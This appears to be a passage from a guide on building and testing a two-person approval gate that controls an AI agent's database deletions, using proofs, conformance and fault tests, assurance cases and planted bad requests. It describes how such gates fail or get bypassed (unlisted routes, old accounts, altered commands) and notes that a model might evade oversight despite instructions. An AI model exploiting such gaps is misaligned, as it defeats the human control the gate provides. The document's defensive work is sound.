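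The most thorough way to narrow the gap between model and software is a *refinement proof*, which shows that everything the code does corresponds to something the model allows, so the model's invariants hold for the code too. L3M cites seL4, an operating-system kernel, as a system whose code has such a proof. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) proves properties of the compiled instructions that run on a blockchain, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Anyone who relies on those theorems still has to show that their assumptions hold on the blockchain they are using, and check whether the plain-English summary of each theorem matches its exact statement.

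A second approach is to write the gate's decision code in the proof language and run the compiled result. Shivakumar and colleagues do this in Agenra, where a compiled Lean program checks each of the agent's tool calls before it runs. The program can require an approval for the exact call and uses up that approval before the call runs, so a retry needs a new one. The proofs assume that the program handles one call at a time and that the tools do only what their descriptions say. They also rely on the ordinary Python code that translates the rules and passes each call to Lean.

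The Cedar team decided against running compiled Lean code. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain that few developers know Lean, that faults in the generated code would be hard to trace, and that the compiler produces C, where a compiler error could cause security problems. The team wrote the production code in Rust instead and used Lean for a model about a tenth of its size. They proved, for example, that the model refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it.

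The team uses *conformance tests* to check that the Rust code behaves as the model does. A program generates millions of random rules and requests, sends each one to both the model and the code, and reports any difference. The tests run daily, for six hours on each part. The team had to design the random inputs carefully, because most purely random rules refer to things that don't exist and test little except the error handling.

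Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the code with the model. Eight others were in the code that reads and formats rules, which has no Lean model, so no proof about the existing model could have found them. For a gate, the equivalent might be the code that works out which database a deletion request names. If that code reads "billing-archive" as "billing", a proof that the gate counts approvals correctly won't reveal the error.

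A model checker's counterexamples can also serve as conformance tests. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) modelled five protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and checked each against 11 security principles, one of which requires explicit user consent before a sensitive action. They found 33 violations in the models, then turned counterexamples into 42 tests of real software to see which faults it had. They used a separate category for false alarms caused by mistakes in the model. When they modelled protocols working together, they found 20 more violations, because connecting two protocols can break a guarantee that each provides alone. A company that has verified its gate and its database separately should therefore also model the connection between them.

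A *runtime monitor* checks the real system as it operates. For billing-archive, the database could look up the approvals before every deletion and refuse if fewer than two are valid for that exact command. Monitors suit rules like the gate condition because a violation happens at a definite moment, when the monitor can block it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes checking an agent's recorded actions against a contract and five invariants, including whether each step was authorised. A monitor that works from records can't check a deletion that was never recorded, so a gate's monitor, like the gate itself, belongs at the database. There it also covers deletion commands from sources that the designer left out of the model.

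None of these checks covers the approvers. No proof or monitor can establish whether Tomas read the request, so Kodathala and colleagues had to assume that the approver decides from the card.

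## Building and maintaining the case that a gate works

The company that owns billing-archive can collect evidence about its gate, such as test results, a route inventory and a machine-checked proof. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the agent propose deletions. To support that decision, the company can write an *assurance case*, a document in which it states a claim, argues for it, cites the evidence and lists the remaining doubts.

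### Claims, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe a strict way to write these cases, based on their work on critical systems such as aircraft. Smaller claims support the main claim, and if they are all true, the main claim should have to be true. Anyone can attach a *defeater*, a stated reason why a claim might be false. Before the case is finished, the company must refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby think the main dangers are complacency and confirmation bias, which defeaters are meant to counter by making it the reviewers' job to find faults.

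They also separate what a test measured from what it is supposed to show. "The gate refused three requests" is a measurement. "The gate refuses every deletion that lacks an approval" is a much larger claim, and the company has to explain how it got from one to the other. One way to judge how much the evidence E supports a claim C is

$$
\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}
$$

which compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose the company is 80% sure that its gate meets the gate condition, and the gate then refuses a request with one approval. A sound gate would certainly refuse, but so would most faulty ones, because the fault is probably somewhere else. If nine in ten faulty gates would pass, the company's confidence should rise only from 80% to 82%. A set of tests that only three in ten faulty gates would pass should raise it to 93%.

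Different tests can also share a weakness. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) repeats an old warning from safety engineering that diverse evidence need not be independent. For example, if the tester's route trials and the nightly log check rely on the same list of database accounts, both will miss any account left off it.

### The case for billing-archive

The main claim should be specific: "In this release of the gate, with these settings, a deletion of billing-archive runs only if two of Ines, Tomas and Ruth have approved that exact deletion and their approvals are still valid and unused." The company then adds its exception for emergencies. Each part of the gate condition gets its own branch of the case, and the approvers' judgement gets a separate one.

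| Branch | A doubt to answer | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route is checked | An old account can still delete data | Attempts on a decoy by every route in the inventory | Routes missing from the inventory |
| Approvers are distinct and authorised | One person controls two accounts | Staff records and a trial with a volunteer | Borrowed phones |
| Approvals cover the exact action | The command changes after approval | Trials with one altered argument, and a proof of the binding | A screen that shows the wrong action |
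| Approvals are valid and unused | A withdrawal arrives during the count | Controlled tests of overlapping events | Changes that no version number tracks |
| Approvers exercise judgement | Tomas copies Ines | Planted bad requests | Bad requests unlike the planted ones |

The last branch is separate because, in a single overall score, excellent evidence about signatures could hide poor evidence about people.

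Choosing the right claim may be harder than supporting it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements; investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves. A requirement to gate only the "delete database" command would be a similar mistake.

The case also has to match the decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. That case supports funding more work rather than deploying the agent, because some of the controls and evidence don't exist yet. A company with an incomplete route inventory could honestly write a similar case.

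A clean record is more valuable when there is also evidence about the design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that someone who is already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect it to keep running without a failure for about ten times as long as it has so far, but only if conditions stay the same.

### A test programme

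| Trigger | Test | Claim supported | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to code, permissions, approvers or models | Refusal tests, each with one approval missing or invalid | The changed gate still makes each check | Changes that nobody noticed |
| Every day | Attempts to delete a decoy on the live system by each known route | Known routes are closed | Unknown routes and brief openings |
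| Every night | Comparison of executed deletions with approval records | Each deletion had matching approvals | Approvals that only look genuine |
| Every quarter and after major releases | Fault injection on a copy | The gate fails closed | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Whenever the gate or its tests change | Mutation testing | The tests would notice a missing check | Checks the gate never had |
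| About once a month, at random | A planted bad request | Approvers exercise judgement | Unfamiliar kinds of bad request |
| Twice a year, once at night | A drill of the emergency override on a decoy | The override works and stays within its limits | Behaviour in a real emergency |

A new model counts as a change even if the gate's code stays the same, because the model may send requests that no earlier model sent. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, treats prompts, tools, models and context as parts of the agent's "source", so a change to any of them can require new tests.

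A fault in Oathpost, a system that checks agents' actions against a policy, shows why the tests need unusual inputs. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested four components that should all consult the same decision service before an agent acts. One of them never consulted it when the request contained certain unusual numbers. Depending on the settings, that component either refused the action or failed to stop it, and it recorded no decision in either case. The 180 hand-written test cases missed the fault, but five of 1,360 generated cases exposed it. A gate's refusal tests should therefore include generated requests, and the tester should check that each one leaves a record.

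Updating the case by hand may be too slow. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that cases for agents track changed assumptions and the events that make a claim invalid. The company could link each claim to its latest test result and have software mark the claim as unsupported if the test fails or if something relevant changes after the test. A person would then decide whether the agent can continue.

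### Injecting faults

In *fault injection*, a tester deliberately breaks part of the system to see how the rest responds. For the gate, the tester could fill the log's disk, disconnect the list of approvers, or stop the gate between counting the approvals and starting the deletion. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) adds less obvious faults, such as partial responses and out-of-date stored data. An old copy of the approver list might still include an engineer who has left. In each trial, the gate should detect the fault, refuse the deletion, and not run it on the old approval count when service returns.

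Shaw also tested whether Oathpost keeps complete records when its parts fail. The system is supposed to save each decision before announcing it. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault across 70 runs, five of them without faults, and sent about 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the log exactly once.

A result like this is convincing only if the checker could have found a missing record. Shaw therefore weakened the database so that it confirmed each record before saving it to disk, then crashed it five times. The checker found seven lost decisions, at least one from each crash. A company can test its own checker by deleting an approval record from a copy of the log.

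The effective sample is smaller than the number of requests, because records are most at risk in the fraction of a second around each fault, and most faults occurred only five times. Shaw also built the system and ran everything on one laptop. By default, Oathpost lets an action run and records a warning when no decision is available. Actions under its fail-closed setting never ran without a recorded approval from the decision service, but an operator has to choose that setting. The copy of the gate used for fault tests should therefore have the same settings as the live gate.

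### Comparing what ran with what people approved

A nightly program can look for bypasses by comparing the database's own log with the gate's approval records. An approval with no matching deletion usually has a harmless explanation, since the gate may have crashed before running the command. In Shaw's fault runs, the log held decisions for 287 requests whose senders never got an answer, so an approval record is weak evidence that the action ran.

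The comparison should cover the whole command. When Shaw made the four-component system drop the arguments from requests, the decision often stayed the same. In 97 of the 217 affected cases, only comparing the recorded request with the original revealed the problem. For example, a gate that lost the instruction to make a final backup might still report two approvals and a successful deletion.

The approval log needs protection too. Many systems link log entries in a *hash chain*, where each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But losing the newest entries shortens the chain without breaking it. After each of Shaw's five database crashes, the remaining chain still passed verification. Copying the latest fingerprint to a separate system helps detect entries that someone deletes later, but not entries that the gate never saved. Comparing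 the approval log with the database's log can reveal both problems if the database's log is complete.

### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* measures whether tests would detect a fault. A developer makes copies of the gate, removes or changes one check in each, and runs the usual tests on every copy. Suppose the gate makes six checks: that there are two approvals, that they have not expired, that the approvers are on the list, that they are different people, that the digests match, and that nobody has used the approvals before. The quarterly test described earlier withholds approvals or lets one expire, so it would detect the removal of only the first two checks. The other four copies would pass, so the company needs at least four more trials.

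Shaw made 149 changed copies of the code that carries requests to Oathpost's decision service. The tests detected 76, or about half, but 55 of those could no longer produce a decision, which almost any test would detect. The tests detected only 21 of the other 94. Some of the 73 they missed had harmless changes, but others exposed gaps in the tests. For example, the original tests would have missed the loss of a field that records on whose authority the agent acts.

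A copy that refuses everything because it has crashed provides little evidence about the quality of the tests. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by giving each changed copy an expected reason for rejection and a small example of the failure. A copy of the gate with no expiry check should fail the tests specifically because it accepted an expired approval.

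A perfect test score doesn't establish that the route inventory is accurate. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a test of 24 deliberate faults, including added bypasses, in an authorisation system's description of its routes. The system rejected all 24, but the paper notes that this doesn't show that the description matches the real installation.

### Planting bad requests

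The company can measure how well people review requests by sending them some that it knows are bad. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener gets immediate feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the planted threat images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of these images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such images can score well without getting better at finding weapons. A deletion request planted to test an approval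 gate should therefore have the same format, timing and sender as a real one.

Planted requests can improve performance as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that people searching a screen for rare letters missed fewer of them when extra targets appeared among the trials. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the extra ones. If every planted request names the wrong database, Ines may get better at checking names but no better at noticing a missing backup.

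A high score on planted images doesn't mean that the whole checkpoint works. ABC News reported that US screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover agents tried to bring in banned items. Those tests also covered searches, alarms and procedures, though the result can't be compared directly with the planted-image score, which comes from a different country. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted in 2008 that such failures can come from the equipment, from staff who don't follow the procedure, or from the procedure itself. If Ines and Tomas both approve a planted request, the company should check what their screens displayed before blaming them.

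The company also has to count how many legitimate requests people approve, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted unsafe request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. When the interface showed a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. When it also showed the user's original instructions and linked the action to earlier steps, they approved 24% and 86%. The fuller interface took more effort to use, and the median decision time roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 seconds.

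Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had happened earlier. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains data that the user had said not to share. Planted requests should include cases like this. The volunteers may have been unusually alert because half their requests were unsafe. Approvers who almost never see a bad request would probably miss a larger share of them.

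A small team needs a long time to get a precise result. If Ines catches all 12 planted requests in a year, her true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 10% would take 29 catches in a row. The company could reach 29 within a year by pooling the results of all three engineers, but the average could hide one who rarely reads the requests.

Twelve extra requests a year add little work, but hundreds would be harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A few planted requests do more harm to trust than to workload. Engineers may feel tricked, or dismiss a strange request as another test. The company should tell them in advance that planted requests exist, explain each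 one soon after they vote, and use the results for training before using them for discipline.

The gate must refuse a planted request even if everyone approves it. The safest design is to give the gate a list of requests that it will never run and that the agent can't read. A mistake in the list could then block a real deletion but could not authorise one.

### Checklists, experiments and official guidance

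The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but effectiveness is hard to test. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that the overseers have been trained and that a stop button exists. An experiment can show whether people notice bad outputs and intervene, but it needs time and specialists, and the result may not apply elsewhere. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

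That rule would miss some of the worst cases, because a checklist can produce a clear but wrong result. An auditor who counted signatures in the children's hospital discussed earlier would not have noticed that almost none of the double-checks were independent. For a gate on irreversible actions, the company should plant some bad requests even if the checklist results are perfect.

Even with 20 people using each interface, Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that their best design was no better than a plain log containing the same facts. A company with three approvers can't run a larger experiment on them, but it can use published studies to choose an interface, then use planted requests to check that its own engineers read it.

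Official guidance on evidence is still developing. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that any standard for agents must address the possibility that a model evades oversight even when instructed not to. If a model can do this, a written instruction is poor evidence that a gate works, and a refusal test using the agent's real credentials is much better. On record-keeping, Shaw cites current drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that require a system to save a decision durably before answering.

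*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the oversight duty into checks that a person can take control at any time and can supervise the system well enough to intervene. An override drill could provide evidence that a person can take control, and planted requests could provide evidence that they can supervise well enough. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, so a company should record why it chose its schedule.

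Keeping this evidence may soon matter in court as well. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive into national law. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the directive includes duties to disclose evidence, and courts may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

### Who tests, and what they disclose

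The gate's developers should run the tests after each change, since they know the code and can fix problems quickly. But they are likely to test with the same assumptions that caused a fault, so someone else should choose the expected results, test the routes and plant the bad requests. That person should not be an approver, report to the developers, or have permission to change the gate's settings.

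The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team* recommends that security tests be independent, unannounced and realistic, and criticises the US airport security agency, the TSA, for breaking these rules. Independence from the screeners was not enough to get weaknesses fixed. According to Defense Daily, GAO found that one TSA office produced good tests and had formally reported nine weaknesses since 2015, but the agency's process had resolved none of them by September 2018. Whoever tests a gate therefore needs a way to reach someone who can stop the agent, and each failure needs a named owner and a deadline.

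Managers and customers who rely on the gate should see the exact claim, the version tested, the failures and the remaining doubts. The company can withhold the details of an open route around the gate until it closes that route, but it should still disclose that the gate failed. Approvers should know how the company uses their scores, but not when the next planted request will arrive.

### When a failed test should stop the agent

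When a new fault is discovered in an aircraft model, regulators can require a repair while the aircraft keep flying, or ground them, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. But grounding a fleet is expensive, while most deletions can wait. If the agent proposes 60 deletions a year, pausing for a week delays about one.

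The company should therefore stop all gated deletions as soon as one runs on the decoy without the required approvals. It should also block the route that the test used, because a clean-up program or an old account can still use it after the agent is told to stop. The company should do the same if the nightly comparison finds an unexplained deletion, or if the gate lets an action through during fault injection.

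Other failures need a smaller response. If the gate refuses a properly approved deletion, the company can repair the gate without pausing deletions. If Ines approves one planted request, she needs feedback. If two engineers approve the same planted request, the company should pause deletions until it knows why. A failed override drill is urgent because people may need the override that night, but it doesn't make ordinary deletions unsafe unless the override allowed more than it should.

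After a serious failure, someone should also review every deletion since the gate last passed the same test. With quarterly tests and 60 deletions a year, that is about 15, few enough to ask Ines, Tomas and Ruth about each one. The agent can resume after the repaired gate passes the full set of tests and someone other than the developer who fixed it approves the restart. The test that found the fault should become part of the set that runs after every change.
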